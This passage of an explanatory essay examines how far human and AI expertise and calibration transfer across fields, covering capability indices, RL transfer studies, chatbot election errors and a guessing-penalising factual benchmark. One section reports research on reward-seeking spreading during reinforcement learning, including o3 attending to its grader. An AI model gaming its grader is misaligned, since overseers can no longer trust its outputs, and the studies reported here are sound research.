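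Habits of checking also carry over to new fields, but people need some knowledge of the new field to get the full benefit. Schunn and Anderson give the example of scientists' rule of investigating surprising results. Anyone can adopt the rule, but a person who doesn't know what to expect won't be surprised. An experienced psychologist reading a report on a drug trial can ask whether the two groups of patients were comparable and large enough. But she may not notice a dose that was ten times too low, which a pharmacist would see at once.

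An adviser who has moved to a new field is easier to trust when the advice comes from an explicit method, because the adviser can write down the steps and someone who knows the field can check the facts used in them. Advice based on recognition can't be checked this way, and it may depend on a resemblance to old cases that is irrelevant in the new field.

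## Finding how far an AI system's skill reaches

People specialise largely because practice takes time. A chess master who spends 10,000 hours on chess can't spend them on medicine too. AI developers don't face that choice, because one model trains on text from nearly every field. It can know accounting rules, fraud law and the statistics for spotting odd figures, a combination few auditors have. If human skill is limited to one field mainly because people have no time to learn others, an AI system's skill may reach much further. AI systems would then differ from human experts in the way that matters most to the argument against trusting the 2%.

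Scores on broad tests support this. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of very difficult questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues described it in early 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Almost no one could come close to that, because a specialist in one discipline can't answer specialist questions in most others. But the total score, like a bot's total in a forecasting contest, doesn't show how much accuracy varies by subject.

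### What a common factor shows

If skill is general, models that do well on one test should do well on others. To check this, researchers arrange the scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then look for a common factor, which is a single number for each model, and a rule for each test that turns this number into a score. They choose the numbers and rules that reproduce the grid as closely as possible. If little is left unexplained, one factor is enough.

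In this made-up grid, one factor explains everything:

| Model | Factor | Mathematics | Code | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 1 | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Older | 2 | 50% | 45% | 20% |
| Newer | 3 | 70% | 65% | 30% |
| Newest | 4 | 90% | 85% | 40% |

The mathematics score is always 10 plus 20 times the factor, the code score is 5 plus 20 times the factor, and the tax score is 10 times the factor. The correlation between any two tests is therefore 1. Yet the newest model gets 60% of the tax questions wrong, and relying on its tax advice because it scored 90% in mathematics would be a serious mistake.

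A buyer could use the mathematics scores to choose between these models for tax work, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough. To predict a model's tax score, the buyer would need other models' tax scores, because the rule for the tax test comes from those. Nobody has scored a range of models on how well they can tell whether their successors are scheming, so that column of the grid is empty.

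The correlation could also arise without any transfer between fields. Newer models are usually larger, and developers improve them in many fields at once, so scores in different fields would rise together even if learning mathematics did not make a model better at law. Similarly, the children with the biggest feet in a primary school tend to be the best readers because they are the oldest.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes

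Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a common factor to combine 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistics resemble item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

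1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet should score about 27% and GPT-5 about 73%. With a slope of 0.3, they should score about 5% and 95%. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark with a steep curve reaches its ceiling quickly, while one with a shallow curve can separate models over a wider range.

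In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they were tested on. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, says the method can also detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress.

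This works only if one number describes each model well. Two models with the same index have the same expected score on every benchmark, even if one is better at law and the other at code. The index therefore leaves out how much a model's skill varies between fields, which someone needs to know to decide whether a model's record in code justifies trusting it with legal work.

Other researchers have found signs that a single number isn't enough to describe ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. It also cites Epoch AI's own analysis, which found signs of a second dimension among models alone and named it "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

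A further criticism is that equal steps on the index may not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The index directly measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks. It is still useful for tracking progress over years, which is mainly what Epoch AI built it for.

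### Training on one field and testing on others

Researchers have to train a model on one field and test it on another to find out whether skill carries over. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Breaking Barriers* for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. They began by comparing each of 18 openly available models with disclosed training data to its version from before reinforcement learning. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code, and a mixed group of questions about medicine, law, finance and facts in tables.

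On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. But eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own fields, and 12 got worse outside them. Three models lost more than 23 points outside their fields, and without those three the average change there would have been a gain of about 1.3 points. The median model still lost about 2.5 points, so the decline doesn't come only from those three.

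The results varied by field in ways the average does not show. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 points on the mixed group. Training on mathematics alone improved code, and training on code alone improved mathematics. Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the structure of the reasoning. Proofs and programs both proceed by definite logical steps, while a legal question may require interpreting a long document and weighing conflicting evidence. Similarly, in the human results, explicit methods carried over to new subjects better than the recognition of familiar cases did.

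The 18 models differed in their training methods as well as their subjects, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a small model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained on mathematics, another on code, and the third on questions from other subjects that required knowledge. None improved significantly on the other two fields combined. The copy trained on mathematics got better at code but worse at the knowledge questions.

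The copy trained on knowledge questions got worse at them but improved at mathematics. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning contains the elements of structured reasoning, so practice at the first helps with the second. A simpler possibility is that the training improved a more basic skill than reasoning, such as finishing an answer in the form the grader accepts.

One model trained on finance fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Guessing would get about a third of them right. A model scoring 3% is probably failing to state its answers properly, so the drop to 1% is weak evidence that it forgot any medicine. The same model fell from 64% to 48% on a benchmark of true-or-false claims about tables. This looks more like a real loss of accuracy, because the first score was well above guessing.

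Hu and colleagues conclude that the limits stay the same when the training method, the starting model or the amount of training changes, but their results are slightly less uniform. When they trained a different small model, from the Llama family, on mathematics, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and a statistically significant 1.41 points elsewhere. The gap between gains inside and outside the field was still about five points. It grew during the first pass through the training problems and then levelled off.

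### Imitation and reinforcement

A second experiment gives a more hopeful result. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-weight model that had only been pre-trained. They trained copies on the same mathematics problems in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, a copy learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, but only those that reached the right answer. With reinforcement learning, a copy wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was right. The table shows some of the results.

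| Benchmark | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Code | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
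| Detecting made-up facts | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Both methods raised the mathematics score about equally, so the score alone gave little reason to prefer one. But the copy that learned by imitation got much worse at following instructions, while the other kept that ability. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 20 existing models, which varied widely in size and training data. So whether a mathematics record is a good sign for other fields may depend on how the model was trained. The closest human comparison is between a student who memorises model answers and one who works through the problems, though students who memorise answers don't usually lose other skills.

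To summarise transfer in one number, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index:

index = (average relative gain on the other tests ÷ average relative gain on mathematics tests) × 100%.

A relative gain is the change divided by the starting score, so an improvement from 10% to 20% is a 100% gain. For tests that need little reasoning, the index after reinforcement learning was 29.3%. Nearly nine-tenths of that came from the conversation test, because its starting score was low. Without that test, the index would have been about 5%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore did little harm outside reasoning tasks, but it didn't help much.

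Huan and colleagues suggest that the methods differ because reinforcement learning works on answers the model already produces, and so changes the model less. On mathematics problems, it mainly made logical words such as "but" and "so" more likely, while imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task. Their measurements of the model's internal activity only partly fit this explanation. On the tests that need little reasoning, the average internal shift was almost the same after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after imitation (38.2). Yet one copy improved on those tests and the other got much worse, so the size of the change can't fully explain the losses.

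*Breaking Barriers* and this experiment seem to disagree, but they started with different kinds of model. Huan and colleagues began with a model not yet trained to answer questions, and almost any training might make such a model better at answering them. Hu and colleagues avoided models of that kind. In both studies, training on mathematics often helped with code but did little for medicine, where the gain was only 2.6 points even in the more encouraging study. As Yin and colleagues found with open-ended conversation, training on checkable problems can help a model in another field but still leave it far behind one trained in that field.

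These figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026, which are much larger and train on far more varied tasks. Hu and colleagues found that larger size did not improve transfer within a family of models, but their largest model had 32 billion weights. It is unclear whether results from small models hold for large ones.

### Wrong answers about voting

Even a model with very broad skill can fail on an ordinary question if it lacks the facts. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies online disinformation, tested chatbots on questions from voters before the November midterms. It found problems in 29% of the answers to general questions in English, classing 16% as incomplete or unclear, 6% as outdated and 6% as inaccurate. The outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% in all, could have misled people enough to affect their ability to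 vote.

Voting rules are hard for a model that learned from old text. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that they differ across all 50 states, and that a deadline that was right two years ago may be wrong now. Before the 2024 election, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company didn't retrain Claude often enough for it to keep up with individual elections, and that models sometimes make information up, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘Scary’: Officials concerned for role AI can play in elections*. In 2026, *Voters are using AI to fact check* described OpenAI's plan to give ChatGPT reliable information on registration, deadlines and polling places through the organisation Democracy Works.

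Stale information explains only some of the errors. ISD classed equal numbers of answers as inaccurate and outdated, and an incomplete answer may omit something that was in the training data. The chatbot Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4, 2026, instead of November 3. US federal elections have fallen on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November for well over a century, so a model that can do competition mathematics should be able to work out the date. Election Day in 2025 was November 4, so Muse Spark may have recalled the old date instead of calculating the new one, which would make the error partly stale information and partly a failure to use a skill.

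A tester could separate the causes of a chatbot's errors by asking each question twice, once as a voter would and once with the current official rules attached. Errors that disappear the second time come from missing or outdated facts, and better sources would fix them. Errors that remain come from misreading the rules or reasoning badly about them. The distinction matters more to a developer than to a voter, who gets a wrong answer either way. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still tell voters less than state and local sources do.

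Human professionals' knowledge also goes out of date, as when a lawyer moves to another state and relies on the old state's rules, but the lawyer knows about the move. A model receives last year's rules and this year's question in the same form, and nothing in the wording shows that the rules have changed.

### Habits that carry over with the skill

Training can also spread a habit that nobody intended to teach. Højmark and colleagues mention a program that earned a reward for collecting a coin at the far right of a game level. It learned to run to the right, because that had always led to the coin. If a designer moves the coin, such a program may still run and jump well, but towards the wrong place, because its mistaken aim has carried over to the new level along with its skill.

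*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to study how such traits spread. In words, the equation is

change in average trait = selection + transmission.

During training, part of the change in a trait's average comes from selection, as answers with the trait earn more reward and so become more common. The rest comes from transmission, as the trait itself changes within the answers. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked some features of its internal activity. They held each answer's trait score fixed so that only selection could change the average. A feature's initial association with right answers predicted the direction of its change, but not the size.

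Training that rewards only success can make a habit common if attempts with that habit succeed slightly more often. Suppose a model thinks about what the grader wants in 10 out of 100 attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the rest 50%, and each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success rate. Each round then multiplies the habit's odds by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, so its share rises to only 11.8% after one round but reaches 81% after 20.

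Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, describes these pressures with a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Extending the example shows why variety would matter. Suppose a trick works on only one kind of task and multiplies its odds by 1.5 in each round, while the general habit of thinking about the grader works on every kind and multiplies its odds by 1.2. After 20 rounds on the same kind of task, the trick's odds have grown about 3,300-fold and the general habit's about 38-fold. If the 20 rounds instead cover 20 different kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick's odds grow only 1.5-fold, while the general habit's still grow about 38-fold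 because it works in every round.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis, reached a similar hypothesis using a simplified mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training, provided the tasks were varied enough. This is a problem for the hope that reinforcement learning on a wider range of checkable tasks will produce skill at uncheckable ones. The same variety that might spread skill could also spread reward-seeking, and on an uncheckable task a reviewer would have trouble telling which of the two had produced a convincing answer.

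The experimental evidence is mixed. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reward-seeking is a natural result of scaling up reinforcement learning, since attending to the grader works under almost any reward, and they found that it increased during o3's training. But vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

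Good habits can carry over in the same way. OpenAI added a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, to a model's broader post-training. The examples came from health, law, engineering and other realistic settings. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and improved on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking.

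### Testing a model and testing a person

A model is much easier to test than a person. Green and colleagues got answers to their matched marble puzzles from fewer than half of the basketball experts they invited. Hu and colleagues could run 18 models and their earlier versions through 16 benchmarks. A tester can also start a new copy for every question, so the model doesn't improve during the test as the basketball experts did. The results from one copy apply to every copy with the same weights, instructions and tools, whereas one auditor's results apply only to that auditor.

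Identical copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If five independent experts are each right 80% of the time, a majority of them is right about 94% of the time, but five copies of a model with the same accuracy may do no better than one. Asking several copies helps catch random slips, such as an arithmetic error that only one of them makes, but not a false belief that all of them learned in training. If a company asks 1,000 copies the scheming question and each answers "about 2%", it has learned only that the system is consistent.

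A model's record can also become outdated suddenly. People change slowly, so an auditor's results from last year are a fair guide to this year's, but a developer can retrain a model in days and release it under a similar name. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, training by imitation quadrupled a model's mathematics score but lowered its instruction-following score by 27 points. A buyer who had checked only the earlier version would not have known about that drop.

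The table sets these likenesses and differences side by side.

| | Human expert | AI system | How alike they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Years of practice in one field, plus a few general methods | Text from nearly every field, plus extra training in some | Very different |
| Feedback | Good where outcomes are quick and clear | Good where a program can check the answer | Alike, since neither can learn from outcomes that nobody observes |
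| Identical copies | None, so the errors of a group partly cancel out | As many as the computers can run, all with the same blind spots | Very different |
| Cost of testing | High, with few questions per person | Low, if somebody knows the answers | Different where answers exist, alike where they don't |
| Where boundaries fall | Between familiar and unfamiliar cases, often within one profession | Often between structured and loosely structured reasoning, or at recent and local facts; retraining can move them | Partly alike, but a person's weak spots are a poor guide to a model's |

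## Checking whether confidence falls outside the field

Being less accurate outside a field does much less harm if the adviser recognizes it. Suppose two advisers answer questions that have two possible answers, and each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 55% of the time outside it. The first is 90% sure of every answer, while the second is 90% sure inside the field and 55% sure outside it. A client who acts only on answers given with at least 80% confidence will act on all of the first adviser's answers outside the field, 45% of which are wrong, and on none of the second's. On the 0-to-2 Brier scale, where lower is better, the first adviser averages 0.74 outside the field and the second just under 0.50, about the score for giving both answers equal odds.

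The second adviser is no use outside the field either, but a client can safely ask about anything, because the adviser's stated confidence shows when to look elsewhere. With the first adviser, someone else has to work out where the field ends. That is hard with a human specialist, and harder with an AI system whose weak spots don't match the limits of any profession.

### Bridge players and their contracts

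Contract bridge is a card game in which two pairs of players bid for a contract. The pair that wins the bidding undertakes to win at least a stated number of the 13 rounds. Each player has private cards, so the players usually can't be sure whether the contract will succeed. In a 1987 study by the psychologist Gideon Keren, 16 expert players and 28 amateurs estimated the probability that contracts would succeed.

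The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities closely matched how often the contracts succeeded. The amateurs were overconfident, most of all when they felt certain. Experts gave a probability of 100% in only 2.5% of their ratings and were right every time. Amateurs gave it in more than 29% of theirs and were right 78% of the time. The experts' perfect record covers few ratings, so it is less telling than how rarely they claimed to be certain.

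Keren's explanation was that a bridge player judges a series of related items. Each rating answers the same kind of question and the result arrives within minutes, so a player who has felt "fairly sure" about hundreds of contracts can learn how often that feeling was right. General-knowledge questions are mostly unrelated. Someone who learns that they overestimated Miami's population is little better at judging whether they know the date of Magna Carta. If Keren is right, calibration is partly a skill learned on one kind of question, and there is little reason to expect it to carry over to another.

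Good calibration may not even extend to every question about bridge. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive players predicted their own results before each session and got feedback afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with the others and remembered their past results without bias, but their predictions were still overconfident. Playing bridge and getting regular feedback therefore aren't enough to make someone's forecasts about bridge well calibrated. These were different players from Keren's, though, so the two studies don't show one person being calibrated about contracts and overconfident about sessions.

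### Weather forecasters on general knowledge

The most direct test is to ask people who are very well calibrated in their own field about something else. Weather forecasters are the obvious choice because few professionals have matched their calibration. When they gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. In 1985 Keren reported that they were no better calibrated than students on general-knowledge questions.

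This result is central to the claim that experts misjudge where their skill ends, but it appears mostly as a one-line summary in other people's work, without scores or the number of forecasters. The comparison also changes both the field and the kind of judgment. A forecast is about a future event, while confidence in a general-knowledge answer is about whether one's memory is correct, and some psychologists think people judge these differently. The forecasters might have done better on an unfamiliar forecasting task, such as predicting elections. The result fits Keren's account of related items, but it can't show how much worse the forecasters did because the subject changed.

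Researchers who study calibration are another group worth testing, since they know about overconfidence. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested eight of them, including themselves, on 500 questions. Participants judged which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two events came first, and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that their answer was right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared the experts with 12 untrained people and with 15 who had practised on similar questions in earlier experiments and received feedback on their calibration.

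| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |

All eight experts were underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff think the experts were so determined to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. Knowing about the bias had changed the direction of their error without reducing it much. Their overall calibration was no better than the untrained group's, and the trained group was better calibrated than both.

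The same two psychologists had earlier found that graduate students in psychology were no better calibrated on questions about psychology than on general knowledge. This suggests that people's confidence may be no more reliable inside their field than outside it. Calibration can fail to carry over only if a person has first learned it in some field, and most subjects don't teach it.

### When the questions get harder

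Moving to an unfamiliar field usually makes questions harder, so a judge's confidence should fall by as much as accuracy does. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this directly. They split their 500 questions by how close the two numbers behind each one were. Comparing two cities of nearly equal size is hard, for example, while comparing a large city with a small one is easy. Participants got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones. The researchers then calculated

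sensitivity = (average confidence on easy − average confidence on hard) ÷ (accuracy on easy − accuracy on hard).

A score of 1 means that confidence fell exactly as far as accuracy, and 0 means that it did not fall. Untrained people averaged 0.37, so if their accuracy fell by 24 points, their confidence would fall by about nine. The experts averaged 0.60, which is clearly better but still well short of 1.

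The trained group averaged only 0.30, no better than the untrained group. Training had lowered their confidence to suit the practice questions but had not made them better at telling hard questions from easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore suspected that the group's good overall calibration was partly luck, since the test happened to be about as difficult as the training. They estimated that the trained group would be best calibrated on a test where they got about 63% right. On a harder test they would probably be overconfident again.

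This may help explain why calibration training doesn't transfer well between subjects. When petroleum engineers trained on general questions, their improvement carried over only to a limited extent to questions about their own work. If people learn to say "70%" where they used to say "80%", the correction is right only in subjects where their old figures were too high by that amount. It would be better to judge the question as well as one's own feeling about it, as in "I'm fairly sure, but this is the sort of question people get wrong". The two psychologists were above average in sensitivity even among the experts, but they reported that they hadn't consciously done this and didn't know how they had managed it.

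### Ranges that are too narrow

The comparison between information technology experts and students that Larrick and Feiler report comes from *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). The researchers asked 43 IT professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, the same 40 questions, half about the IT industry and half about the university. Each group was expert on one half and ignorant of the other, so the researchers could compare people's answers inside and outside their field.

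On questions that asked for a percentage, people's 90% ranges contained the true value 44% of the time inside their field and 41% outside it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People did notice that they knew less outside their field, and they widened their ranges roughly in line with their larger errors.

A range contains the true value if its midpoint is off by no more than half the range's width. Suppose the true figure is 46%. A student answers "20% to 40%", so the midpoint is off by 16 points, but the range extends only 10 points on either side. A professional answers "33% to 43%", so the midpoint is off by 8 points, but the range extends only 5. The professional's answer is twice as close and twice as precise, yet both ranges miss the true figure. A client who asks the professional therefore gets a better estimate, but not a range that is 90% likely to contain the true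 value.

The balance did not hold on questions that asked for a quantity. People's ranges on these questions contained the true value 43% of the time inside their field and 36% outside it, mainly because the students' ranges were too narrow on questions about the IT industry. McKenzie and colleagues suspect the numbers were too large for the students. The true values averaged over 27 billion on the IT questions and about 12,000 on the questions about the university. Someone with no feel for a quantity may also be unable to judge how far off a guess about it could be.

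In a second experiment, 136 other students looked at the percentage questions and predicted how often each group's ranges would contain the truth. They expected 75% for experts and 48% for novices. Their prediction was nearly right for the novices but far too high for the experts, whose confidence is dangerous partly because other people share it.

Experience can also make overconfidence worse. Yates, McDaniel and Brown found that graduate students of finance were more overconfident than undergraduates when predicting stock prices. By contrast, auditors gave 98% ranges for account balances that contained the right figure 93% of the time. But researchers had first trained the auditors in detail to express uncertainty, so their auditing experience can't fully explain the result.

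### Claiming to know things that don't exist

A person who feels knowledgeable may stop checking whether they know a particular thing. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning tested this in 2015 by asking people how much they knew about a subject, such as personal finance, and then how familiar they were with a list of terms, some of which were invented. People who rated their knowledge highly were more likely to claim they knew the invented terms, even when warned that some terms were made up.

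To test whether feeling expert was the cause, the researchers gave some participants an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable and then claimed to recognise more places that didn't exist. This is the strongest part of the study because the quiz changed how expert people felt while barely changing what they knew. A run of success can apparently produce the same overclaiming that self-declared experts show. But the invented terms and places belonged to the subject in which people felt expert, so the study is more about gaps in knowledge within a field than about confidence outside it.

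### Who stays cautious

Calibration may transfer poorly between fields even when differences between people persist. In *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, the same people answered general-knowledge questions and predicted the winners of basketball games. They picked the right answer more often on general knowledge but were more overconfident about it. The researchers also found "substantial individual consistency" across the two subjects, so a person's performance on one helped predict their performance on the other.

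People who combine expert estimates can make use of calibration that is consistent across subjects. They often ask each expert some questions with known answers, then give more weight to the experts who score well. The questions normally come from the experts' field, but weights based on questions from outside it can still work better than weighting every expert equally. This could not happen if calibration in one subject were unrelated to calibration in another.

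The result fits Keren's weather forecasters better than it seems. Suppose one engineer's 90% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time on general knowledge and 50% of the time on engineering, while another's contain it 40% and 30% of the time. The general-knowledge test correctly shows which engineer to trust more, but it overstates how much to trust either, since even the better engineer's 90% ranges miss the truth half the time on engineering questions.

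Calibration studies also differ from professional work because participants have to answer every question, while people at work can decline. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants could not report confidence below 50%. In his joint paper with Kahneman, Klein observed that the weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists he had studied typically resisted requests for judgments outside their competence. This was an impression from fieldwork, not a count of refusals. He and Kahneman suggested that people may learn the limits of their expertise in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. So a forecaster who is badly calibrated on a general-knowledge test might never have volunteered those answers at work.

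The financial analysts in the same paper had no such reluctance. Clients pay them to say which shares are underpriced, so answering feels like part of the job. Experts can more reliably decline questions outside their field when the boundary is easy to see, as it is between meteorology and medicine.

### The same price in politics and weather

Prediction markets show how much the meaning of a stated probability can depend on the subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades on two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, where a contract pays one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance. Le fitted the equation

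log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds implied by the price.

A 70% chance has odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, and its log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If a is 0 and b is 1, prices can be read directly as probabilities. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme.

On Kalshi, b was 1.83 for political contracts between a week and a month before the outcome, and 0.69 for weather contracts in the last hour. With a at zero, a price of 70 cents would mean about an 82% chance in politics and a 64% chance in weather. Political prices were also too cautious on Polymarket. Different people trade in different subjects, so a market isn't a single judge. Many political contracts also depend on the same few elections, so the figure for politics reflects fewer separate events than the number of trades suggests. Even so, someone who had learned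 to read Kalshi's weather prices would be underconfident when reading its political ones, whereas the usual worry is overconfidence.

### Scoring a model for admitting ignorance

For a long time, tests of AI models did not reward caution. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. Verifiable rewards in reinforcement learning create the same incentive to guess during training.

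*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that penalises guessing. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models. The test has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer without search or other tools, and are told that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

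One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. Another AI model grades the reply. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The main score is

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions.

Partial answers and abstentions earn nothing, and a wrong answer cancels out a right one. A second measure covers only the questions a model didn't get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but "guess rate" is plainer.

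Only three models scored above zero in the original results. The table gives the accuracy and guess rates of four models, and two columns calculated from those figures. The last column leaves out partial answers.

| Model (2025) | Correct | Guess rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
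| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered equally many questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave many more wrong answers. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed this difference. The guess rate isn't enough either. Haiku declined to answer most often, but it got so few questions right that more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Someone who has just received an answer from a model wants to know the figure in the last column, which depends on both how much the model gets right and how often it declines to answer.

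A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how often it guessed. Jackson and colleagues found that some models with high scores on a broad index of intelligence did badly because they guessed too often, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranked lower on general tasks, did comparatively well. Larger models got more facts right but did not consistently guess less. A company therefore can't infer from its system's record in proofs and code that the system will hold back when it lacks the answer.

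### Results by field

No model had the best net score in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics and sixteenth overall.

These rankings show that reliability varies between fields, but not whether a model becomes more cautious in the fields it knows least. A low net score in law could mean that a model knows little law, or that it guesses more about law than about other subjects. The net score follows from two other figures (as percentages, with partial answers counted among the failures):

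net score = accuracy − guess rate × (100% − accuracy).

Suppose a model knows 70% of the answers in one field and 30% in another. If it guesses on half of the questions it can't answer, it scores 55 in the first field and −5 in the second. If it guesses on only a tenth of them, it scores 67 and 23. Guessing less adds 12 points in the stronger field and 28 in the weaker one, so the guess rate matters most in the model's worst field. Finding that rate requires measuring each field separately.

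The guess rate also depends on more than self-knowledge. Under this scoring, answering raises a model's expected score when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, since the average gain is the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong. Suppose a model has a 100% chance of being right on 40 questions, 60% on another 30 and 10% on the last 30, and its confidence matches these chances exactly. It should answer the first 70 questions, getting 58 right and 12 wrong on average, and abstain on the other 30. It would then "hallucinate" on 12 of the 42 questions it didn't answer correctly, a guess rate of 29%, despite perfect calibration. The instructions tell models to avoid wrong answers but don't state the penalty for one, so differences between models may partly reflect how much risk they accept.

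Jackson and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The questions are all in English and lean towards sources from English-speaking countries. An OpenAI model wrote them, which could favour that company's models. The penalty is also arbitrary. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36.

### From 4% to 59%

By late 2026 models knew far more of the answers, but the leading ones still differed widely in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October the firm had measured rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at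 high effort share the lowest rate, 4%, on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must answer about 12% wrongly to end up with that score. That is about 12 of every 21 questions it fails to get right, a guess rate of 57% (rounding in the published figures could move this by several points either way). It is therefore one of the more frequent guessers on the test, and it ranks first because it seldom lacks the answer. This works well for most users, since only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. In a field where it knew a third of the answers instead of four-fifths, the same guess rate would make more than half of its answers wrong.

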